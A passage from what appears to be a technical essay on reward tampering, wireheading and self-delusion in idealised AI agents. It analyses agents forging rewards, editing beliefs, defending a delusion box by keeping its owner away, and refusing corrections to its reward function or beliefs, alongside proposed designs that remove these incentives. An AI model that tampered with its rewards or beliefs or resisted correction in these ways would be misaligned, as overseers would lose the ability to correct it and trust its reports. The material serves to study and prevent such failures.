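Suppose the bridge agent is honest but unsure, and gives equal weight to the bridge collapsing once in ten crossings and to it never collapsing. Crossing every day is worth 0.5 × 4.74 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.37, which is less than the detour is worth, so the agent takes the detour. Then a flood closes the detour for five days and the agent has to cross the bridge. If it survives, the weight it gives to the bridge being dangerous has fallen to 0.37. Crossing every day now seems worth 8.05, more than the detour, so the agent keeps using the bridge after the detour reopens.

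This confidence is rational. Suppose a thousand agents use safe bridges for 20 days and another thousand use dangerous ones. All of the first thousand survive, along with about 122 of the others. Of these survivors, 89 per cent are on safe bridges, so a survivor that knows nothing else should be 89 per cent confident that its bridge is safe. The 122 are wrong because they happened to get misleading evidence. A self-deluded agent would be certain of its safety from the first day, whichever kind of bridge it used.

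AIXI's growing confidence also has a limit, because it applies only to the actions AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one always safe and the other a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it receives the same percepts whether or not the jump would be fatal, and it can't learn from them which is true. It becomes sure that it will go on living but may always believe that the jump would kill it. A self-deluded agent can lose even that belief, because it can choose what to believe about actions it has never tried.

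AIXI stays alive here by never finding out what the jump would do. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually do as well as possible in every environment it considers, so it has to find out. A computable environment might match the real one exactly until the agent tries something new, and then give it a high reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such agents have to try everything and so end up destroyed or incapacitated. For strongly optimal agents, the proof assumes that they can't reach a "heaven" of near-maximal reward. These agents die from exploring and may have no false beliefs.

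### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI have long argued that it can't conceive of its own death. Since none of its hypotheses contains AIXI, it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

*The Problem with AIXI* presents the complaint as a dialogue between a critic and a defender. The defender suggests training AIXI with small punishments as it approaches a cliff. The critic objects that AIXI may suspect a large reward at the bottom, and that it will notice that the punishments stop when nobody's hand is near the button. The defender suggests adding programs that halt to AIXI's hypotheses. The critic replies that a program that reproduces the history and then halts is always longer than some program that reproduces the same history and continues.

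The reply doesn't prove as much as the critic wants, because AIXI averages over all programs rather than relying on the shortest one. If it takes 20 extra bits to make a program halt when the anvil falls, that program still has about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. So AIXI assigns some probability to its own death, as Martin and colleagues' definition implies, but that probability may start out too small to make it careful.

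Experience might raise that probability. Another commenter on the dialogue imagines an AIXI that runs on machines in several places. If it destroys one machine, it can no longer see or act there, so it can learn what damage does to it without dying. With only one machine, it would have to learn from what happens to other agents. The critic doubts that it could, because AIXI doesn't think of itself as one of them and could learn nothing directly about itself even from a physically identical agent.

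*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that might do better. Each hypothesis such an agent considers covers a whole universe that includes the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. It can then treat what it learns about similar agents as evidence about itself. Meulemans and colleagues use this idea to explain how agents come to cooperate, but such an agent could also, in principle, learn from the wreck of a similar machine that an anvil could destroy it too.

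### Missing probability as ignorance

Martin and colleagues' results depend on interpreting missing probability as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter, in the paper that introduced the perilous environment, argue that interpreting it as ignorance is just as natural. A hypothesis may stop making predictions because it is flawed, even though the world continues. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death.

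Wyeth and Hutter interpret a semimeasure as a credal set, which is a set of probability measures that each divide the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. To get a single value from this set, they use the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set. An agent that maximises this value chooses the policy whose worst-case expected utility is highest.

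If rewards are never negative and 0 is one of them, the agent's values stay the same, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever, which is also what death pays. In the perilous environment, though, the only rewards are 1 and 2. Always taking action 2, which loses half the remaining probability each time, is worth ⅔ if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, and the same policy is worth

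Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ · (1 + 2⁻ᵗ) = 1 + ⅓ = 4/3

That is more than the 1 the agent would get from always taking action 1, so its preference reverses. If the missing probability was in fact the probability of death, the agent will probably die within a few steps.

With negative rewards, the ignorance reading makes the agent more careful. In the river example, no percept has any probability after the jump. If −2 is one of the possible rewards, the worst continuation is a reward of −2 every day forever, so the jump is worth −20 and the agent takes the detour. These values match the last column of the table, but here the designer didn't have to add a death state.

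The ignorance reading also changes which delusions benefit the agent. An agent with negative rewards no longer gains by believing that it is about to die, because any probability it doesn't assign to a percept is treated as probability of the worst continuation. It still gains by becoming certain of the best percept, so it still has an incentive to believe that the bridge is safe.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability. The most common proposal, Solomonoff normalisation, roughly speaking ignores any hypothesis that has stopped making predictions and rescales the rest so that the probabilities sum to one. An agent that did this could never expect its percepts to end. It could represent its own death only as an endless run of blank percepts, which brings it close to the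 AIXI the critics had in mind.

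## False inputs and false beliefs compared

A false thermometer reading and a false forecast can both lead the greenhouse robot to leave its heater off on a freezing night. The two cases differ in what the robot still knows, which affects whether it can protect itself and find its mistake.

### One cold evening

Suppose the robot reads its thermometer every evening before it decides about the heater. The evening is cold before 90 per cent of frosty nights and 20 per cent of mild ones. A cold reading raises the robot's probability of frost from 0.4 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. Leaving the heater off is then worth 0.25 and lighting it is worth 0.9, so the robot lights it. A warm reading lowers the probability to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08. Leaving the heater off is then worth about 0.92, so the robot leaves it off. On average the robot gets 0.912 a night, slightly more than the 0.9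 it would get by always lighting the heater.

Suppose the evening is cold and a frost is coming. The cold affects a robot's thermometer, the reading affects the robot's belief, and the robot combines that belief with its utility function to make a choice. The robot can tamper with any of these stages.

If the agent sets a delusion box to report a warm evening every night and remembers doing so, the readings carry no information. Its probability of frost stays at 0.4, so it lights the heater, and it loses only 0.012 a night because it knows not to rely on the readings. If it instead overwrites its probability of frost with 0, it leaves the heater off, even though the thermometer works and the log contains the cold reading. If it replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, it correctly gives frost a probability of 0.75 but has no reason to light the heater.

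Forging sensor readings doesn't help a robot that wants living plants, but it may greatly help one that works for reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter distinguish the inner reward, which a human judge gives for the actual state of the world, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In chess, the judge might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The observed reward is d(inner reward), where the function d represents the tampering. An agent that has set its reward sensor to always read 1 receives 1 even when the judge gives −1, though it may still see from the board that it has lost.

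Majha and colleagues list six things an agent might tamper with: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation signal, the process that produces observations, the belief, and the rule that updates the belief. Their diagrams show which of these affect which others. An agent has a reason to tamper only with something that affects its reward. If it computes its reward from its observations, it has a reason to forge them, and if it computes its reward from its beliefs, it has a reason to edit those too.

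The table below adds the stored history and the difference between editing one probability and editing all of them.

| What the agent changes | Does it still know the facts? | Does it still guard itself? | Can evidence correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward in its percepts | Yes | Yes, if its death would end the forged reward | It has no false belief to correct |
| Its whole observation | It knows what it knew before but learns nothing new | Only against dangers it can foresee | Yes, once it turns the box off |
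| Its stored history | Only those that the remaining record supports | Only against dangers it can infer from that record | Often, because new percepts are genuine |
| One probability | Most of them | Against most dangers, but not the one it dismissed | Yes, unless it chose 0 or 1 or keeps rewriting the number |
| All its probabilities, to make a perfect future certain | No | No | No |
| Its rule for updating beliefs | At first | Less and less as the world changes | No, because it reads all evidence by the new rule |
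| Its utility function | Yes | Only if the new function gives it a reason to | Evidence corrects its beliefs but not its goal |

### What each agent protects

If the bridge agent has a delusion box that turns every reward into 1 for as long as the agent lives, always taking the detour is worth 10, and crossing the bridge once before returning to the detour is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) = 9. The agent therefore takes the detour. It is even more cautious than an honest agent, which would cross if the risk of a collapse fell below 2.4 per cent. The agent with the box gains nothing by crossing, so even a risk of one in a million keeps it off the bridge.

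The box user and the agent that has made itself certain the bridge is safe both have a believed value of 10. The agent that trusts the bridge crosses it every day, and its actual value is 4.74. The box user's actual value is 10, because its utility is the reward it receives and it will keep receiving 1. It is therefore right about its own future, although its designer may be disappointed.

The box user also has a reason to defend the box. If the owner removed it, the agent's value would drop from 10 to 8. The agent gets the same forged reward every day, so it loses nothing by spending all its time keeping the owner away. A reward-seeking agent can therefore come to resemble a survival agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that computer viruses, which are very simple survival agents, can already be hard to stop.

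By contrast, an agent that is certain its future will be perfect whatever it does has no reason to protect its body, its memory or even its false belief. It might destroy itself by accident, and if it didn't, its owner could probably switch it off easily.

The contrast between false inputs and false beliefs depends on what the agent falsifies. An agent that uses a delusion box can see threats only if it leaves the useful part of its observations intact, and it has a reason to avoid them only if they could end its reward.

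### Harder cases

An agent may forget that it switched the box on, though in Ring and Orseau's model this can't happen while its history is intact. Suppose the greenhouse robot loses the part of its log that mentions the box and believes the forged warm readings. It now gives frost a probability of 0.08 every night and leaves the heater off, which is actually worth 0.6, compared with the 0.9 it got while it remembered the box. Nearly all the harm comes from the forgetting, which gives the robot a false belief without changing ρ.

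This robot may still recover, because a working thermometer would give a warm reading on only 52 per cent of evenings. If each night's weather is independent, every warm reading multiplies the odds that the sensor is stuck by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. If the robot starts with odds of one in a thousand that the sensor is stuck, 11 warm evenings in a row make a stuck sensor the more likely explanation, even if the box also hides the dead plants. A box that mixed in some cold readings would be harder to detect.

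The goal-seeking agent has a different problem, because it has to blind itself to use the box. How much this matters depends on how long it stays blind. The robot that wants to see a ripe tomato needs only one forged observation, but a prediction-seeking agent has a reason to stay blind permanently.

When a blind agent remembers the box, its knowledge goes out of date at a rate it can work out, but it doesn't acquire false beliefs. If a sound bridge has a 5 per cent chance of becoming weak each day, an agent that last saw it sound 20 days ago gives it a 36 per cent chance of still being sound. It may then turn the box off for a day and look. An agent that has set the chance of a weak bridge to zero never sees a reason to look, because it is already certain that the bridge is sound.

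When an agent edits a single belief, sound reasoning can spread the error to its other beliefs, even though the agent seems better off for keeping the rest of its knowledge. For example, a robot that sets its probability of frost to zero still watches for fire. Suppose it leaves the heater off and then finds its plants dead, and that disease kills them on one night in a hundred. An honest robot that had left the heater off would consider frost about 40 times as likely a cause as disease. The deluded robot has ruled out frost, so it blames disease, sprays the plants and leaves the heater off again. Like any realistic agent with a mistaken belief, it may also refuse an engineer's offer to correct its forecast.

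### Exchanging probability for utility

The table treats a changed probability and a changed utility as different things, but they can produce exactly the same choices. Expected utility depends on the product of the two. *Utility vs Probability*, a post on LessWrong, uses this to make an agent act as if it held a false belief without giving it one. Let X be an event that the agent can't affect. The value of an action a is

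P(X) · u(a | X) + P(¬X) · u(a | ¬X)

Multiplying the odds of X by a positive number k has the same effect on the ranking of actions as multiplying every utility by k in the worlds where X happens.

Before it reads the thermometer, the greenhouse robot's expected gain from lighting the heater is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. If it divides its odds of frost by 12, from 2:3 to 1:18, its probability of frost falls to 1/19 and the gain becomes a loss of about 0.05. If a second robot keeps the probability at 0.4 but divides its utilities on frosty nights by 12, its expected gain is 0.03 − 0.06, a loss of 0.03. The two losses differ only because the first robot has to rescale its probabilities to sum to one, which doesn't affect how it ranks its options. Both robots leave the heater off, the first because it underestimates the danger and the second because it knows the danger but cares a twelfth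 as much about what happens on frosty nights.

The equivalence still holds after ordinary learning. A cold evening multiplies the odds of frost by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The first robot's probability rises to 0.2, the second's rises to 0.75, and both now light the heater. A commenter on the post explains that multiplying the probability of every world that contains X by the same factor is equivalent to observing evidence for X. The agent has in effect started with evidence it never received, and it goes on learning from there.

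The two robots no longer behave alike if the first writes 1/19 back into memory after each reading, because it then ignores the cold evening while the second responds to it. To keep their behavior the same, a designer would have to reduce the second robot's utilities again after every cold reading.

It also fails if the robot sets the probability of frost to exactly zero and a frost then occurs beyond doubt, because the updating rule gives no forecast in that case. If the robot had instead multiplied its utilities by zero, it would know that there was a frost but be indifferent to how it responded.

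When the agent can affect the event, multiplying the event's utility isn't enough to copy the effect of a false belief. A collapse of the bridge already has a utility of 0, so multiplying it changes nothing, and an agent with true beliefs would keep taking the detour. A designer would have to raise the utility of a collapse to 10, the same as a lifetime of safe crossings. The agent would then cross, knowing that it would probably die. The right number depends on what the agent expects from each alternative, so a designer can't choose it without access to the agent's own estimates, as *Utility vs Probability* explains.

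Some goals cannot be reproduced by a change in beliefs. A robot that wanted its plants to freeze would have utilities of the opposite sign, and multiplying a utility by a positive probability cannot reverse its sign. A prediction-seeking agent's utility function refers to its own forecasts, so changing its beliefs also changes its utilities.

The post recommends changing utilities because false beliefs are dangerous and may be unstable. A commenter asked for a case where the two changes would lead to different behaviour. The reply conceded that the known proposals for false beliefs had all seemed to fail, so changing utilities felt safer, and later added that altering one probability means keeping many related ones consistent. The two changes also differ in what a repair requires. The owner can repair the robot that undervalues frosty nights just by restoring its utility function, because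 its forecasts are still good. The robot with the false forecast also needs its accurate information restored.

### Does either agent deceive itself?

Ring and Orseau describe the delusion box as a way for an agent to deceive itself. In ordinary deception, one person knows something is false and gets another to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two puzzles that arise if self-deception works the same way. The static puzzle is how one person can believe a claim and its opposite at once. The dynamic puzzle is how anyone can fall for a trick they know they are playing on themselves.

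Intentionalists hold that people who deceive themselves do so on purpose. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, gives the example of a man who believes he is bald and, because of this, comes to believe he is not. He holds both beliefs but never puts them together, since nobody could accept the contradiction of being bald and not bald. Davidson explains this by supposing that a boundary in the mind keeps the two beliefs apart.

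Davidson also distinguishes evidence that a claim is true from a motive for believing it. The bridge agent that judges by its new belief has a motive, a believed value of 10, but no new evidence about the bridge. In Davidson's account, however, the true belief has to survive and help sustain the false one, whereas an agent that simply overwrites ρ no longer has the true belief. A robot with two modules would match the account more closely. The first module would keep the correct probability of frost, and the second would act on a false one, which the first would rewrite whenever it drifted towards the truth. Such a robot might still protect itself if the first module could also control the heater.

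The deflationary view explains self-deception without an intention to deceive oneself or a divided mind. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argues that comparing self-deception with ordinary deception creates needless puzzles. On this view, someone is self-deceived if they acquire a false belief because a motive biased how they treated the evidence, and the evidence they had favoured the opposite belief. Mele presents these conditions as sufficient but doesn't claim that all of them are necessary.

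Some support comes from a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. The difference was much smaller among men. Mele sees no need to suppose the women intended to deceive themselves. They may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully, because they found it threatening.

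Critics reply that people often want something to be true without coming to believe it, and that an intention to believe would explain why they sometimes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another answer, that people are less likely to favour a comforting belief when being wrong would have serious consequences for them. This tendency would offer some protection in the bridge example, but an agent that judges the consequences by its new belief leaves out the real ones.

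Mele accepts that deliberate self-deception is possible and gives the example of Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class. Ike knows this is false but expects to forget. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. This solves both puzzles, because Ike never holds the two beliefs at once and has forgotten the trick by the time it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many real cases seem to happen instantly and involve a tension that Ike doesn't feel. The robot that forgets its delusion box is in much the same position as Ike.

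A program that edits its beliefs directly doesn't have to wait as Ike did. It can write a number into memory without first being persuaded that the number is right. In the formal model, it doesn't have to forget the edit either, because the new belief depends only on past percepts and actions in the world, not on any record of the edit. A physical robot, however, might find a log entry recording that it had lowered its probability of frost to save fuel. If it had left frost a small probability, the entry would be evidence against its own forecast, so it would have a motive to delete the entry as well.

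On either view, a reward-seeking agent that knows its rewards are forged isn't self-deceived, because it has no false belief. The goal-seeking agent isn't either, as long as it remembers the box. A robot that gave frost a probability of 0.75 and then overwrote it with 0 is a better candidate for self-deception, although it bypasses the evidence instead of misreading it. A robot that replaced its updating rule, so that it treated every reading as evidence of a mild night, would fit Mele's conditions more closely.

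### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. They would float in a tank but wouldn't know it once inside, so the machine combines a delusion box with forgetting. A person who remembered the tank could enjoy the illusion and still worry about a fire in the building, but someone who had forgotten it would depend entirely on whoever looked after the tank.

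Many people say they would refuse to enter an experience machine. This makes sense for someone who wants real friends and judges the machine by their present beliefs, because they can foresee that they would only seem to have friends inside. Someone who judged it by the beliefs they would hold inside would enter. But the refusal may have other causes. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asks people to imagine that they have been in a machine all along and may now leave. If they would rather stay, their first answer may have reflected a preference for the life they already had. Some of the objection would also disappear if friends could enter the machine together and meet there.

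Heinisch's definition of wireheading covers the machine. It distinguishes an agent's true utility, computed from the world as it is, from a substitute utility that the agent computes from its model of the world. An agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between the two, and it wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for such gaps. The deluded bridge agent meets this definition, with a substitute utility of 10 and a true utility of 4.74.

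The reward-seeking agent that uses the box fits the definition only if its true utility is what its designer wanted, because by its own utility function both numbers are 10. Critics of the definition objected that this agent does exactly what its specification requires, and that only the designer's intentions make its behavior look like cheating. I think they are right about the reward-seeking agent, but their objection doesn't apply to the bridge agent, which does badly by its own standard.

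People have no designer, so their true utility is harder to identify. If it were genetic fitness, using contraception would count as wireheading. Heinisch replies that this follows only for someone who takes fitness as their real goal. But then a person whose only real goal is pleasure, and who has an electrode implanted to get it, isn't a wirehead, even though the word comes from such electrodes. One defender of the definition accepted this result, while a critic thought any reasonable definition should cover the electrode case.

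Majha and colleagues avoid the question of true utility by looking at behaviour. They ask whether an agent with access to its own parts acts differently from one that can affect only the outside world, and they count acting on those parts as wireheading. They concede that this may include some desirable changes. A robot that found its thermometer reading five degrees too high and corrected it would be wireheading by this definition, though its beliefs would become more accurate.

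## Designs meant to remove the incentive

A designer could lock the greenhouse robot's memory and seal its thermometer, but a more capable robot might get around these protections. Several researchers have therefore looked for designs under which an agent would gain nothing by tampering, however capable it became.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard designed an agent that would have no use for Ring and Orseau's delusion box. It computes utility in two steps. It first looks for the program q that best explains its history of actions and observations, with an advantage for simpler programs. It then computes utility from the hidden states of that program. If z is one possible sequence of hidden states,

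u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

For the robot, z could record whether the plants are alive, and u_q could be 1 if they are. The history includes the robot's own instructions to the box. If the robot tells the box to report living plants, the model attributes the report to the box, and the probability that the plants are alive stays the same, so the robot gains nothing by forging the report.

An agent that overwrites its own observations may earn less reward. In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value, and it can overwrite what it observes. An agent that watches the real variable is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that always overwrites its observations can only guess, so it averages 0.5.

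The agent suffers this loss only if it needs the information. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent in a deterministic world would stop valuing observation once it had learned the exact model, but he replies that the physical world is never that predictable. Information can be useless in an unpredictable world too. If fuel were so cheap that lighting the heater was worth 0.99 a night, the robot would light it after a warm reading as well as a cold one, so it would lose nothing by forging the readings. Hibbard's argument also rests on two small examples, and he offers no proof for a broad class of agents.

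The designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model of the world. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a person's name, description and photographs, which it matches to something in the model. The specification may match nothing, or several things. A robot told to look after "green plants with red fruit" might match that description to plastic plants.

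The design also gives the agent a new target for tampering, the model q. If the robot can write to the memory that holds q, it can install a model in which the plants never die, and u will then be 1 every night. Hibbard argues that an agent can't judge a new model by forecasting the results of adopting it, because those forecasts would come from the old model. It has to judge the new model by how well it explains the history. A model without frost explains a log full of frosts very badly, even if it predicts that every plant will survive. This is a good rule for choosing beliefs, but it helps only if learning is the sole way to change q. Hibbard's proof that his agent won't modify itself assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.

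Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes another difficulty with computing utility from a learned model. The model is only approximate, so the utility is too, and both should improve as the agent learns. But an agent that maximises its current, approximate utility may predict that these improvements will change what it pursues, and act to prevent them.

The book's first remedy is to separate learning from acting. One agent only learns the model, using data from many simple agents that each talk to a single person. Its score depends only on how well the model fits a history that is already complete, so it can't raise the score by reporting a false model. A second agent receives the model and acts on it. That agent might still overwrite its own copy, and the argument about scoring doesn't rule this out. The book's preferred design is a later one, in which the agent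 also models itself.

### Rewarding an agent for its beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) worked out when an agent rewarded for its beliefs would tamper with them. They draw the agent's situation as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when there is such a chain, the diagram alone isn't enough to establish that the agent has the incentive.

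Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and it can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It earns the most by covering its whole view with pictures and then looking at the goal area. They propose a remedy, which they credit to Hibbard, of computing the reward from the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses for planning. A good summary includes the fact that the diamonds are pictures.

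The agent might then tamper with the predictive model that turns its history into beliefs. Suppose the greenhouse robot's reward each morning is the probability it assigns to the plants being alive, minus 0.1 if it burned fuel. Without the heater, frost kills the plants on four nights in ten, and dead plants stay dead. Lighting the heater every night earns 0.9 each morning, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot could instead light the heater tonight and install a model in which the plants never die. It would then never light the heater again.

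If the robot adds up the rewards that the new model will produce, this plan is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, so it installs the model. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent score every future moment with the beliefs that its *present* model would form. They then distinguish two kinds of agent, which match the realistic and ignorant agents described earlier:

- An agent that considers tampering (the realistic one) foresees that it would leave the heater off from tomorrow. It expects only 0.6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about 1.30, from then on, so the plan is worth about 2.07. It has a reason to protect its model.
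- An agent that ignores tampering (the ignorant one) rates the plan at 9, the same as leaving the model alone, so it has no reason to change the model or to protect it.

Claim 8 of the paper is that an agent of the first kind may have a reason to preserve its predictive model. Claim 9 is that an agent of the second kind has no reason to influence its predictive model if the reward function is fixed, the model is private, and the agent assumes that its later selves won't treat a change in the model as information about the world. A model is private if neither it nor the beliefs it produces affect the world except through the agent's actions.

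The fundraiser whose confidence attracted donors and the trader that inflated its debt both break the privacy condition, because other people could read their beliefs. In a similar example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Claim 9 doesn't apply in such cases. An agent that ignores how a new model would affect its own choices may still consider how the model would affect other people.

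Even when the conditions hold, the reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly. One model might store 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour under the second. An agent might also find a belief state that the reward function misinterprets and aim for it. The agent has no reason to alter its model, so the encoding stays the same and a designer could in principle learn to interpret it. If the observations never reveal whether the agent has done its task, its beliefs will contain nothing worth rewarding.

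Claim 9 removes a motive to tamper but doesn't give the robot a reason to refrain. If the false model ran slightly faster than the true one and saved a little power, a robot indifferent to tampering would install it.

Everitt and colleagues also consider basing reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a designer can reward the agent only while its history matches that policy. In the grid, that policy is to move one step up, move one step right and then stop. The agent can't gain by forging anything, but a designer who already knows the right moves could program them directly.

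### Keeping the expected belief constant

A different approach uses the reason why ordinary learning couldn't make the robot more hopeful on average: a Bayesian learner's expected later belief equals its present one. For a hypothesis H and possible observations r,

Σᵣ P(r) · P(H | r) = Σᵣ P(H and r) = P(H)

If the robot plans to write 0.01 into memory whatever it observes, its expected later probability of frost is 0.01 instead of 0.4, which breaks the rule. Planning to write any other hoped-for value also breaks it. In both cases the robot knows in advance which way its belief will move, so it is not learning.

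In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter use this rule to restrict an agent that is unsure of its own goal. The agent treats its rewards as evidence about its human judge's utility function, and tries to maximise that function. It has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B predicts the state each action leads to and the reward the agent will observe there. C gives a probability to each candidate utility function, so it also predicts the reward the judge would give in each state.

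In one example, a chess agent can steer the game to a neutral position or lose it. Two candidate utility functions both give the neutral position 0. The first, the true one, gives a loss −1, and the second gives it 1. The distribution C assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor read 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The agent can foresee that it will become certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

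Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if B and C agree on the probability of every reward in every state that might result. After the forged loss, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but C assigns it 1/3, so the agent may not forge the loss. After an honest loss, both assign it 1/3. The agent would then be certain of the second function with probability 1/3 and of the first with probability 2/3, so its average belief would not change.

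Under this restriction, the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

where the sum runs over all states s and utility functions u. This is Theorem 14 of the paper. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent can't gain by forging it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it actually receives, because the rule fixes only the average.

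The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering, which helps when nobody can interpret the agent's internal states. But C has to agree with B whenever the sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest working C out from a few states in which the designer knows the sensors are accurate. In their simulation, which had 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, two such states were enough. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose to forge the highest reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only actions that didn't forge the reward.

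Some forgeries pass the test. If the two utility functions were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would leave the probability of each reward unchanged, and an agent that lost would learn the wrong goal. (The paper also lists this swap as permitted in the chess example, but there it fails the test after a loss, because B would assign a probability of 2/3 to a reward of 1.) The agent has no motive to make the swap, though the rule allows it. A candidate utility function might also value the observed reward itself, forged or not. Such a function fits any evidence, and if C gives it enough weight, the agent will want to tamper.

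### Applying the rule to edited beliefs

Theorem 14 protects C, the agent's beliefs about its goal, but not B, which contains the beliefs this kind of robot would most want to edit, such as the probability of frost. If the robot sets that probability to 0, it expects the plants to survive without the heater, but it still expects the right rewards for living and dead plants. B and C therefore agree in every state, and the edit is allowed. The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so there is no later action for an edited belief to influence.

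A designer could extend the rule to ρ by barring any action after which the agent's forecast, averaged using its current belief, would differ from its present forecast. The robot could then no longer set its probability of frost to 0 or 0.01 outright, but it could still deceive itself with a lottery. Suppose it uses a random number to set that probability to 0 with probability 0.6 and to 1 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.4, as the rule requires. When the robot believes 0, it leaves the heater off and expects 1. When it believes 1, it lights the heater and expects 0.9. Its believed value averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, the value of a perfect forecast. Because the random number is unrelated to the weather, the actual value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.9 for always lighting the heater.

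An agent that judges by its new belief would therefore still have a reason to play the lottery. The rule stops it from becoming more hopeful on average, but not from becoming more certain without evidence. To prevent both, the agent would have to change its forecast only in response to an observation, and only by the amount the observation justifies, which is Bayesian updating.

Something also has to enforce the rule. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent that maximises utility under a constraint will choose actions that remove the constraint. An agent that can write to B and C could make them agree wherever it liked.

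### Small errors and self-modification

Most of these results assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek and colleagues calculated what happens if it falls slightly short. They consider an agent that can replace its own policy and whose choices, judged at the start, are worth at most ε less than the best available. At step t, the value it can expect from then on may have fallen below what its original policy would earn by as much as

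min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

Discounting causes this. Seen from the start, a loss at step t is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹, so a very large loss in the distant future can look smaller than ε. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and by step 67 it reaches 10, everything the agent could have earned. Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. With these numbers, the chain could act perfectly for 66 steps and as badly as possible from then on, and the loss would still look smaller than 0.01 at the start.

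These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would decline this fast. They assume that nobody can correct the agent along the way, and they see the result as a reason for more research on how to correct agents.

Mistaken beliefs turn out to be less harmful in their model. If the agent optimises perfectly, but its probabilities for the next percept are off by at most ε at every step, it loses at most

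2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

and this limit doesn't grow with time. The agent never makes a change that looks bad under its own beliefs, and those beliefs stay nearly right. Take the bridge agent that puts the risk of collapse at 0.01 when it is really 0.1. Its error is 0.09, so the formula limits its loss to about 8.95. Its actual loss is 8 − 4.74 = 3.26, and it would be the same if the agent couldn't modify itself at all.

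This result assumes that the agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, doesn't depend on which modifications the agent has made, and can't be changed by the agent. If the agent can change its belief, the error may not stay small.

The argument about policies then also applies to beliefs. A belief covers every possible history, so the bridge agent could install one that is accurate for the first 55 days but implies that the bridge is perfectly safe from day 56. Under its current belief, the loss from this change is 3.26 × 0.9⁵⁵, just under 0.01. An agent that tolerates losses of that size might accept the change, perhaps because the new belief takes up less memory, and would then start to cross the bridge on day 56.

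### The cost of guarding a belief

An agent that protects its beliefs from corruption may also resist having them corrected. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a second version of the grid, in which the reward function initially rewards rocks, although the user wants diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reward-seeking agent uses these squares to make both worth collecting and gathers everything. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function and accounts for tampering avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that uses its present reward function but ignores tampering neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares, so it ends up gathering diamonds.

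The choice between the last two depends on whether the designer is more afraid of an accident that damages the reward function or an agent that won't let anyone repair it. The same choice arises for beliefs. An agent that considers tampering would refuse to let the engineer overwrite its estimate of the bridge's risk, while an agent that ignores tampering would let either the engineer or a stranger overwrite it. The rule about expected beliefs can also block a good correction. If the agent knows that the engineer is going to replace 0.01 with 0.1, its expected belief differs from its present one, so the rule forbids the change.

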